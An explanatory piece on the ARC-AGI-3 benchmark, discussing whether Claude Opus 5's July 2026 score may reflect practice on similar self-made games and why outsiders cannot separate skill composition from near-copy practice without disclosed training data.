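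The designers tried to make ARC-AGI-3 harder to prepare for by making the private games unlike the public ones, but developers could still make their own practice games once the format was public. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, far above Claude Fable 5, and The Decoder, an AI news site, suggests that Anthropic may have prepared it with such games. The two models were statistically tied on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Some of Claude Opus 5's advantage may therefore have been specific to ARC-AGI-3. This comparison doesn't cover models released since.

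ARC Prize also compares public and private scores to look for overfitting. The comparison is hard to interpret for ARC-AGI-3 because the foundation's paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while its current testing policy describes the public games as harder.

Composition could explain how practice on one set of games helps with another. A model that has trained on mazes, guards and moving obstacles separately might only need to work out how a new game combines them. The designers also intended each game's later levels to combine ideas from its earlier ones. But a model trained on many games almost identical to the private ones could get the same score with much less composition.

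Anyone with access to a model can test how its results change with how long it reasons or how much it remembers. But outsiders would need to know what the model trained on to tell whether it combined skills it had already learned or had practised on near-copies of the task, and the leading developers don't disclose their training data in enough detail. Outsiders therefore cannot say how many of the games' mechanics were new to GPT-6.2 Astra, or whether any model has succeeded at a type of reasoning absent from all its training. They also cannot attribute a failure to missing training, because a model may have practised the reasoning many times and still get the answer wrong.
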